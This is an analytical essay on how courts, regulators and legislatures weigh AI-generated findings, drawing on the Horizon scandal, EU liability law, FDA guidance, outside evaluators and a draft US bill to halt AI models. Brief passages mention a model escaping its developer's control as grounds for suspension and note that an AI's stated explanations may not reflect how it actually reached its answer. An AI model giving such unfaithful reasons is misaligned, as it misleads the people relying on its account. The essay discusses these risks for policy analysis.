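The proposal seems to work well for the police officer's chatbot, but it would do less for the additive finding. One federal hearsay exception covers statements with "sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness", and a judge who applied it to a finding nobody can explain would presumably have to ask about error rates and validation, just as under Rule 707. The consumer could also hire a toxicologist to testify based on the finding, since expert witnesses in federal court may rely on inadmissible hearsay if other experts in their field would reasonably do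 so. The judge would then have to apply Rule 702 to the toxicologist's testimony.

### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is preparing rules that give judges more discretion. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that a court could require a party offering evidence it acknowledges is AI-generated to identify the system, its training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to supply evidence that the output is valid and reliable. If a court found that a party had not disclosed that its material was AI-generated, the material would be presumed inadmissible. The province's Civil Rules Committee has sent the draft to the attorney general, and its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, expected revised text in November 2026.

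Prompts caused particular difficulty because they can distort the AI's answer, but they can also reveal a lawyer's strategy, and solicitor-client privilege arguably protects them. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system to compare a worker's *lack* of productivity with that of colleagues, when the neutral question would be about productivity. He told Wilbur that the draft would not force a party to disclose its prompts, but the judge may exclude the evidence if the party withholds them.

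That makes the party that chose secrecy bear the consequences, which seems right. If the consumer's lawyer had asked the system "How does this additive damage the liver?", the wording might have raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20%. The probability of harm would then be 33% instead of 67%, and only the consumer's side would know.

Under the draft, as Wilbur describes it, a court "may" require evidence of validity and reliability, but nobody has to explain the system's reasoning. A well-tested system that nobody understands could therefore pass. But because requiring the evidence is optional, one judge could demand a full validation study and another could accept a developer's brochure.

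### The cheapest rule depends on the mistakes

Suppose courts or regulators must handle all 135 "harmful" reports from the earlier example, and nobody can explain any of them. In 100, the additive resembles those in a validation study, and 80 of these reports are true. The other 35 concern unusual additives, and only 10 are true. An institution could reject every finding nobody can explain, accept only findings backed by relevant validation, or presume that the system is right. If opponents can never rebut that presumption, the institution accepts all 135.

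The last three columns of the table give the total cost of the mistakes, counting the cheaper kind of mistake as 1.

| Rule | False findings accepted | True findings rejected | Both mistakes cost the same | A wrongful ban costs five times as much | A missed harm costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all inexplicable findings | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| Accept only validated findings | 20 | 10 | 30 | 110 | 70 |
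| Presume the system is right | 45 | 0 | 45 | 225 | 45 |

Each rule has the lowest loss in one of the three columns. Asking for validation works well when the two mistakes are about equally bad because, unlike a burden of proof alone, it provides information that separates reports that are 80% likely to be true from reports that are 29% likely. When one mistake is much worse than the other, that information is not enough to change the decision, and a cruder rule has a lower loss.

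The figures also depend on how often opponents can rebut a presumption. English courts have applied one for a quarter of a century, with disastrous results in one large group of cases.

### Presuming that the computer was right

In England, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required a party relying on a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made the document inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents. Otherwise, the document was inadmissible as evidence of those facts.

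Courts required so little proof under section 69 that it was never a serious test of software. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for the computer behind a shop's tills. The detective knew how the tills worked day to day but had no technical expertise.

In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended repealing section 69. It thought that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from mistakes in entering data. It also noted that a party relying on a document may have no access to the computer that produced it. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the repeal took effect the following year. After that, courts applied an older presumption about machines, under which they took a computer to have been working properly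 until the other side produced evidence that it had not.

By then the Post Office was installing Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu supplied and ran. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted most of these cases.

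Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that the system might be to blame for a shortfall of about £74,000. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways the software might have gone wrong. But the defence never got all the records it had asked for, so McLachlan could not show that any of these faults had occurred at her branch. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

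In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of Misra and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

The presumption was only one of the causes. The Court of Appeal blamed the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's problems and disclose what it knew about them, and many subpostmasters had pleaded guilty, some to avoid a more serious charge. Better disclosure might have saved many defendants even with the presumption in place. But the presumption let the prosecution start from the position that Horizon worked, and left defendants to find faults in records that the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

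It also rested on a mistake about probability. Suppose that among 10,000 branches, ten lose money to theft in a year, and a bug creates a false shortfall in another ten. The software is correct for 99.9% of branches and could fairly be called reliable, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false. A criminal court has to ask how often a reported shortfall means theft, and it can't work that out from the fact that computers usually work.

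The presumption is even less useful for an AI system. When Horizon created a false shortfall, an engineer could in principle have found the fault. But a neural network can run exactly as its designers intended, on good data, and still be wrong about the additive because the pattern it learned does not hold for this chemical. A presumption that the system was "working properly" would then be correct, but it would not show whether the additive is harmful. If a judge inferred harm from it, the manufacturer would have to look for a malfunction that never happened.

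*Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) proposes a two-stage system. The party relying on a computer would first disclose its known bugs, its security standards and how it manages errors and changes. If that disclosure gave reason for doubt, the party would have to prove that the problems had not affected the evidence. This would have helped Misra a great deal, because other branches had reported problems too. It would help the additive's manufacturer less, because a developer may have no list of the questions its AI system gets wrong, and could honestly disclose that it knows of no relevant errors. A disclosure rule for AI findings would therefore also have to require testing.

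In January 2025 the UK's Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed to focus on evidence that software generates and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The AI finding about the additive would count as software-generated evidence, but a reform limited to criminal courts would not apply to a civil claim about it.

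### Easing the injured person's task

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the imbalance that hurt Misra, where one side holds the evidence and the other has to prove its case. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. A 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market earlier. Since the additive has been on sale for years, a consumer who is already ill would mostly have to rely on the older law.

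Under both directives, a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The new directive makes this easier in several ways. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply with the order, the court presumes the product is defective.

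The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if, after any disclosure, the claimant still faces excessive difficulties in proving the point, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, but shows that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The directive's preamble gives two examples of such difficulty that fit the additive case well: the link between a food product and a health condition, and a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

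The directive sets no numerical threshold for "likely". German civil courts ordinarily have to be convinced of a fact, so a claim with a 67% chance of being true would normally fail there. A presumption that requires only likelihood could change that result. The presumption may add very little where courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

If the consumer can show that harm is likely, the manufacturer has to produce evidence against it. The manufacturer can do this without refuting the AI system's reasoning. It can pay for a good feeding study, and a negative result would, as before, lower the probability of harm to 38%. The manufacturer has the money and knows its product, but without the presumption it would have little reason to run the study. Putting the burden on the party that can investigate most cheaply can therefore produce information as well as decide who loses.

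This works only if the evidence is obtainable. If the disease takes 20 years to develop and rats don't get it, neither the manufacturer nor the consumer can produce the study, and the manufacturer will pay because a court presumed something that nobody could test.

Presuming the causal link can be expensive even when everyone agrees that the additive is harmful. Suppose it raises the rate of a liver disease by half, so that 300 regular consumers fall ill instead of 200. The chance that the additive caused any one person's illness is then only about one in three. Under the ordinary civil standard of proof, all 300 might lose, including the 100 it harmed. If courts presume the link for all of them, the manufacturer compensates 200 people it did not harm. The directive presumes causation when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of the defect. The manufacturer would struggle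 to rebut that presumption for any particular person, because there may be nothing in a diseased liver to show what caused the disease.

Courts have faced this problem under the older law, in cases without AI. In *W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The EU's Court of Justice held that a national court could still find one from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the timing and the absence of any family history. It rejected any rule that certain facts always prove causation, because such a rule would reverse the burden of proof. The new directive comes closer to reversing that burden, although the claimant must still show likelihood first.

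The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect when it sold the product, unless the member state has removed this defence. Whether an AI finding counts as "knowledge" for this purpose is unsettled. If it does, the manufacturer has to respond to every such finding from the day it appears, including the false ones. Otherwise, the manufacturer could keep selling the additive after a well-tested system had reported that it was harmful, by arguing that no scientist could explain why.

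### When the AI system is the product

The new directive treats software as a product, so it also applies when an AI system itself injures someone. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a patient's tumour, and nobody can say why. Disclosure may give the patient a copy of the weights and a log of the calculation, neither of which anyone can interpret. A court can order a party to present its evidence in an understandable way, but that doesn't help if the developer doesn't understand the system either. If the court then presumes a defect, the developer can try to rebut the presumption with validation studies, but these measure how often the system is wrong and can't easily show that it wasn't defective in this case.

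One argument for making the developer pay anyway is that it can test the system, buy insurance and spread the cost over its customers, while the patient can do none of these things. The argument against is that the rule may penalise a safer technology. If the system misses 1% of tumours and doctors miss 3%, the developer could have to pay for most of the system's mistakes, while doctors pay only for their careless ones. A hospital might then go back to relying on doctors, even though they miss more tumours.

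The disclosure duty covers only evidence that the defendant has, so a developer that never recorded what its system did may have nothing to hand over. Unless another law requires developers to keep records, the duty burdens most those that keep good records.

The European Commission proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let a court presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault, showed that the output had caused the damage, and made it reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. If a developer had skipped a required test, for example, the victim would not have had to trace the effect of that omission through the network. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

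The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive matters most to people and companies that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. If the finding about the additive was false and destroyed its sales, the manufacturer could not sue the AI system's developer under the Product Liability Directive, because only individuals can claim and lost profits do not count as damage. Companies could have used the AI Liability Directive if national law recognised their loss. Without it, the manufacturer has to sue under ordinary national law, and may have to prove how the developer's carelessness caused the false finding, even though neither of them can explain how the system works.

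## How do regulators contest AI findings, and how are theirs contested?

A company that needs a regulator's permission has to supply whatever evidence the regulator requires. If the company submits an AI finding, such as a report that a new additive is harmless, the regulator can contest it by demanding tests, attaching conditions to its approval or withdrawing approval later. When the regulator relies on an AI finding to ban a product, the company has to contest the finding, and it usually has to persuade a court.

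### How the US drug regulator tests an AI finding

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had handled more than 500 drug submissions with AI components when it proposed a procedure for them. It set this out in draft guidance, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance is not binding, and it covers evidence about the safety, effectiveness and quality of drugs, not food additives. It has seven steps:

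1. State the question that the AI model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's role and say what other evidence will be used alongside it.
3. Rate the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to show that the model is good enough for that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate.

The risk rating combines *model influence* (how much the answer depends on the model compared with other evidence) and *decision consequence* (how bad a wrong answer would be). The FDA illustrates the rating with two hypothetical drugs.

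| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which trial participants can go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High, because a life-threatening reaction could happen at home | High, because patients could get the wrong dose |
| Risk | High | Medium |

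A higher risk rating means the model must perform better and the company must disclose more. The FDA may ask for very little about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may want a full account of the data, training and testing, with test data that was not used to develop the model. The FDA sets no pass mark, but it wants a confidence interval with every performance figure.

Those intervals matter for Drug A because serious reactions are usually rare. Suppose the test data include 30 people who had the reaction, and the model identified all of them as high-risk. As with the additives, a perfect score on 30 cases still allows an error rate of up to 10%. In a trial where 50 participants are going to have the reaction, the model might miss five of them, who would then be sent home.

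The lower rating for Drug B assumes that measuring a sample is a good check on the model. If the filling machine underfills a whole batch, measuring 20 vials will reveal it. But if it underfills one vial in 1,000, a sample of 20 has about a 2% chance of including an underfilled vial. Patients would then depend almost entirely on the model, even though its influence is officially rated low.

The FDA accepts that people may struggle to understand how a model reached its conclusions, so it asks companies for *methodological transparency*, meaning a description of how they developed the model. It does not require them to explain each output, so a model that nobody understands could pass if it did well enough in testing.

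The FDA also urges companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before running the tests. A company that has agreed on a plan can't easily switch to a more favorable test after seeing the results. But only the company and the FDA take part in the discussion, so patients and competitors have little chance to suggest a test that the company would rather avoid.

If the model falls short, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model or stop using it for that purpose. Adding evidence reduces the model's influence, but it helps much only if the new evidence is strong. In the additive example, 10 of the 865 additives that the AI system reports as harmless are in fact harmful, or about 1.2%. If the good feeding study described earlier also found no harm in an additive, the chance that it was harmful would fall to 0.4%. If the small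 study, which detects only 30% of harmful additives, found no harm, the chance would fall only to 0.9%. In either case, the manufacturer could say that the decision no longer depended on AI alone.

### Approving now and checking later

A regulator can also approve a product on incomplete evidence and require more. In a case that didn't involve AI, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011 on the condition that its maker complete another trial. The trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug kept its approval until April 2023.

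Conditions like this suit an AI finding because the later study tests the claim itself. The four-year delay shows why the regulator should also decide in advance what happens if the study fails or never finishes. If approval lapsed automatically, the company would have to argue for restoring it and would have a reason to finish the study quickly.

The model may also change after approval. The FDA wants companies to keep monitoring AI models used in drug manufacturing and to repeat some of the tests if a change affects performance. Otherwise a company could win approval with one version of a model and run its factory with another.

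### What evaluators inside AI companies can see and publish

AI developers make safety claims about their own models, but no American regulator approves those models the way the FDA approves drugs. Outside evaluators check some of these claims, using the access that the companies choose to give them.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can redact confidential information. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can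 redact confidential material and ask for a delay.

The redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed four companies and found that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the report.

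METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. Readers can therefore tell how far they have to take METR's word, although they still can't check its conclusions. Other experts might also have read the missing evidence differently. Six people had full access, but that didn't settle what the evidence meant. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

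Evaluators can still influence what a company claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. According to METR (2026), the updated review anticipated changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the public report. But an evaluator whose access depends on a company's agreement has no power to demand a document or stop a release.

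### Should the government have to prove its case to a court?

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that would give the US government a limited power to block AI models. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that the 37-page bill does not name Anthropic. But Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it translated Anthropic's policy proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices.

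Under the draft bill, outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. To block one, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

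Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would have to consider how suspending a model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

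Cimino argues that the test should be demanding because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, though he agrees that the government must be able to use it when necessary. In June 2026, without a court hearing, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company blocked access to them for all users. A hearing would at least have required a public explanation, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the government gave none.

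Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that the government should be able to block a model first and debate it afterwards, because some mistakes with advanced AI could be irreversible. The government may have little evidence of its own, and its only source of information from inside the company could be an evaluator that the developer picked. Anthropic's draft bill would let the developer pay evaluators and let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits. The rival FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require evaluators to have licences.

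Much depends on whether the government must prove that a catastrophe is probable or only that the risk of one is high enough. Suppose a mistaken suspension would cost $1 billion and a catastrophe $100 billion. By the formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake, suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1%. The government might be able to prove a 5% risk, but a court that required catastrophe to be more likely than not would leave almost every dangerous model in use. Congress could avoid the ambiguity by writing the required level of risk into the law. A lower level is easier to justify for a suspension that lasts only 45 days.

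Anthropic has promised to revise the provisions that override state laws. Cimino said the company was open to further discussion about blocking models.

### When an agency has to defend an AI finding

American courts usually give agencies more leeway than the draft bill would. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court must set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", but it does not decide for itself what the agency should have done.

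The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it expected manufacturers to fit belts that people would detach. The Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts to its choice. Its decision is also arbitrary if it relies on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem or contradicts its own evidence.

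Eighteen days earlier, the same court had been much more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The court upheld the assumption, saying that judges must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science.

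If a US agency banned the additive because of the AI finding, its lawyers would cite *Baltimore Gas* and the manufacturer's lawyers would cite *State Farm*. The manufacturer could also argue that deference to expertise makes little sense when the agency's experts can't follow the finding either. In *Baltimore Gas*, the commission's staff had understood the assumption and discussed its uncertainties.

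The agency's best reply may be to explain why it relied on the system rather than explain the pattern the system found. It could say that the system's reports of harm from similar additives are right 67% of the time, and that leaving a harmful additive on sale would be worse than banning a harmless one. This argument connects the facts to the agency's choice, but whether a court would accept it is an open question.

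The manufacturer could also win by showing that the system does not suit its additive. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit rejected the agency's use of a general computer model of how pollutants spread through the air, because it found no rational relationship between the model and the known behaviour of the chemical. An opponent can make that argument without understanding every step of a calculation.

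### When the reasons come from the model

An agency could ask the AI system to explain its finding and include the explanation in the agency's decision, but Arvind Salem points out in The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* that nothing guarantees that the reason a model gives is the one that produced its answer. The system might write a persuasive explanation about liver enzymes when the finding came from a quirk in how one laboratory formatted its data.

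Courts object to false reasons from people too. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation appeared contrived. An agency that relies on an AI system, however, may sincerely believe the system's false explanation.

Salem also worries that a model may have relied on factors the law forbids, such as race, without the agency knowing. Vendors' licence terms often prevent an agency from examining the training data. Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check that officials followed proper procedures. Salem doubts that this is enough for AI, because officials, unlike AI models, also swear oaths and can become whistleblowers.

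However, the agency can rerun an AI system with a changed input, which it can't do with a human official. Removing the manufacturer's name would show whether the verdict on the additive depends on it. This test can't rule out every improper factor, since the system may infer the company's identity from other details.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes three changes to American law that would make testing part of the court's review:

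- Agencies would keep a file on each AI system used in a decision, recording its purpose, versions, test results and monitoring.
- An agency would have to go through a new public process if an update to the system effectively changed the rule it applies.
- Judges would defer to an agency that had audited its system against set standards, instead of deferring to its general expertise.

An agency could save time and money by reusing one audit for many decisions. But an audit, like a validation study, can't show which findings are false. If the agency banned all 135 additives that the system reports as harmful, it would give the makers of the 45 harmless ones the same answer, that the system had passed its audit. To protect them, courts would have to let each manufacturer argue that its additive differs from those in the audit, or present new evidence about the additive.

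The files would also help people who don't know whether an agency used AI. Torkin Manes' *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes two Canadian cases in which immigration applicants blamed their rejections on a program called Chinook, which the government says is not AI. The Federal Court wanted "clear evidence" that the program had made the decision unfair. In one case, there was no evidence that the immigration officer had used it. Applicants can rarely get such evidence unless the agency has to keep a record and disclose it.

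### Houston's teachers and Arkansas's care hours

Two American disputes over public bodies' algorithms turned on what the people affected could find out. Neither involved a neural network.

The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical program called EVAAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test scores. The software company SAS treated the program's workings as a trade secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, even though they could lose their jobs over them. The teachers' expert had far more access than any teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores. The district did not verify the scores, and it was reluctant to correct a mistake because changing one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

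The judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial, but rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational for a public body to use. The judge reasoned that SAS could keep its secrets, but that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The case settled before trial that October, with the district agreeing not to dismiss teachers over such scores as long as they could not be verified.

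In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, which nurses had previously decided. The Regulatory Review describes how the algorithm cut an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". People who lost hours could not tell from the state's letters which answers in their assessment had caused the cut. Once lawyers could question the people behind the system, they learned that it had mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people.

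In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found that the letters did not adequately explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from using the algorithm on the people who had sued. In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm because the department had not properly notified the public before adopting it.

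The courts in these cases objected to secrecy, poor explanations and a lack of public notice, but did not decide how accurate the scores or care hours were. A determined agency could fix all three problems without improving its algorithm. If Arkansas had used a neural network, it could have published all the weights and invited comments, and people would still not have known why they had lost care hours.

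The Houston settlement would be harder to satisfy with a neural network, and how much harder depends on what "verify" means. If a teacher must be able to retrace the calculation, no neural network could qualify. If it is enough to show that the system is usually right, a good validation study would be sufficient, but a teacher with a wrong score might still have no way to prove that it is wrong.

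### European rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When it allows such a decision, the person can generally contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They are also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach the result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the credit company claimed the information was a trade secret,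 the company would have to show it to a court or data protection authority, which would decide how much she could see.

Even if nobody understands its model, a company can give that kind of explanation by changing the inputs and running the model again. The woman might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the company has the wrong moving date, she can correct it. But the explanation would not show whether people who have moved recently are less likely to pay their bills, so she could not tell if the company was right to count her recent move against her.

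The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain high-risk decisions about people. The additive's manufacturer could not use either right to challenge a ban on its product, because the GDPR protects people's personal data and the AI Act's right covers only listed uses of AI.

It would have to rely on the general duty of EU institutions to give reasons. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic used in animal feed, despite scientific uncertainty. The court held that the institutions could depart from their scientific committee's opinion only if they gave reasons of at least comparable scientific quality. An institution that preferred an AI finding to its committee's advice would struggle to meet that standard if its only reason was that the system had found a pattern.

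### What does a human reviewer add?

Under European law, much depends on whether a person took part in the decision. A company can't avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

A reviewer can be very useful when the error is visible. A nurse who visited the amputee in Arkansas would have seen why "no foot problems" was no reason to cut care. But nobody can tell by looking at the additive whether the AI system is wrong about it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. Green also warned that the policies can make faulty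 algorithms seem acceptable.

The FDA's guidance sensibly recommends that if a person will work with the model, the company should measure the performance of the two together. Suppose an AI system makes 10 mistakes on 200 additives with known effects. A reviewer corrects four of them but also overturns six of the system's 190 right answers. Together they make 12 mistakes, so the review has made the decisions worse.

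A reviewer who can't judge whether the finding is true can still decide what to do about it. They can hear the manufacturer's objections, check whether the additive resembles those in the validation study, and compare the consequences of a wrongful ban with those of a missed harm. The review is more useful if they can also order new evidence, such as the feeding study, because approving or rejecting the report doesn't change how likely the finding is to be true.

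## What can a legislature do when it cannot judge the evidence?

Legislators voting on a ban have less protection against a false finding than a judge or a regulator. No rule of evidence keeps a bad study out of a debate. EU legislation must state its reasons, but Congress doesn't have to give reasons for a law, and few members could assess the technical ones. R Street (2018), a free-market think tank, quotes Senator Ron Johnson on his colleagues' technical expertise: "Most of us are Gilligan." Gilligan was the hapless sailor in a television comedy whose castaways included a professor.

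Members also choose their own experts, and a member who has already decided how to vote can keep looking until an expert agrees. If toxicologists are right about additives 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, a member who consults ten has an 89% chance of finding at least one who calls a harmless additive harmful. The member can therefore produce testimony of harm almost regardless of the truth, and such testimony is only about 1.1 times as likely when the additive is harmful as when it is harmless. From a toxicologist picked at random, it would be 4 times as likely. A committee could recover much of the lost information by asking how many experts the member consulted and what the others said.

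A legislature often can't wait for better evidence before it votes. Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its two-year term, and putting off a vote on the additive leaves it on sale.

### Demanding answers and commissioning new ones

Congressional committees can order people to testify and hand over documents. The Supreme Court confirmed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel testimony it needs in order to legislate. A committee could make the AI system's developer disclose how many analyses it ran and how the system performed in testing.

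Documents are often more useful than testimony. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal papers released soon afterwards showed that one company's top lawyer had called nicotine "an addictive drug" in 1963. But if nobody can explain the additive finding, threatening the developer with contempt won't produce an explanation.

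Congress can instead commission a rival analysis, for example from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. New data would help more than having a second AI system analyze the same 4,000 measurements.

### How Congress relies on budget forecasts

Congress already votes on analysis that most members can't check. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974, publishes about a thousand cost estimates for bills each year. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes the process. The office first projects spending and revenue for ten years, assuming current laws stay in place. For each bill, analysts read the text, study the research and government data, consult outside experts and estimate how people would respond. For example, a $100 subsidy for a million people would cost $120 million, not $100 million, if it attracted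 another 200,000 recipients.

The analysts aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. For changes to the tax code, the law requires them to use figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation, another congressional body. The estimates are advisory, though Congress can use them to enforce its budget rules.

CBO has begun to publish more of its working. By April 2026 it had 25 public code repositories, including code for ten models it had released that year, according to its annual transparency report (CBO (2026)). *A Good Start*, a post in the Substack newsletter libertylensecon, calls this real progress but objects that nobody can yet trace an estimate from the published parts to the final figure. It also calls the tax committee a "black box".

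The U.S. House of Representatives' *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), a bill that has not become law, would make the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publish every model and enough detail for outsiders to replicate each estimate. Where the law keeps data confidential, CBO would have to publish summary statistics. Outsiders could then find coding errors and odd assumptions, although replicating a forecast would not show that it was right. Publishing also takes staff time, and Bureaucracy Times' *CBO's Backlog of Congressional Cost Estimates Surges 40% in Six Months* (2026) reports a queue of 395 bills.

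CBO scores its past forecasts every year. In its review of fiscal year 2025, CBO (2026) compared its June 2024 projections with what happened.

| | Error for 2025 | Average error in past years |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6% too low | 6% |
| Spending | 2% too low | 3% |
| Deficit | 0.7% of GDP too high | 1.1% of GDP |

About a third of the revenue error came from customs duties, mainly because the government later raised tariffs, which CBO doesn't try to predict. Almost any forecast that gives a single number will miss, and an opinion article in RealClearMarkets (2026) takes the review as a reminder that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". Members need to know how far the forecasts usually miss, and whether they tend to miss in the same direction.

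These scores are little help in judging CBO's estimates for individual bills. CBO adds its estimates for new laws to its projection before making the comparison, so a $5 billion mistake about one law can't be picked out of a $334 billion error in revenue. Nobody can observe what the government would have spent without that law either, which is the same problem as with the merger finding. OpenTheBooks, a campaign group, complains that CBO's forecast for the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act went from a $238 billion cut in the deficit to a $300 billion increase, but the second figure is also an estimate.

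Members of Congress can at least question the people who made a Congressional Budget Office forecast. The office's director met more than a hundred members in 2025. But an AI system's developer may have nobody who can explain a finding to them.

### The office Congress closed

Congress once had its own office for technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), established in 1972. It produced about 750 reports and other papers. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it, and its reports set out options without recommending one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how the OTA took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. In 1984 the Pentagon asked the OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and it refused.

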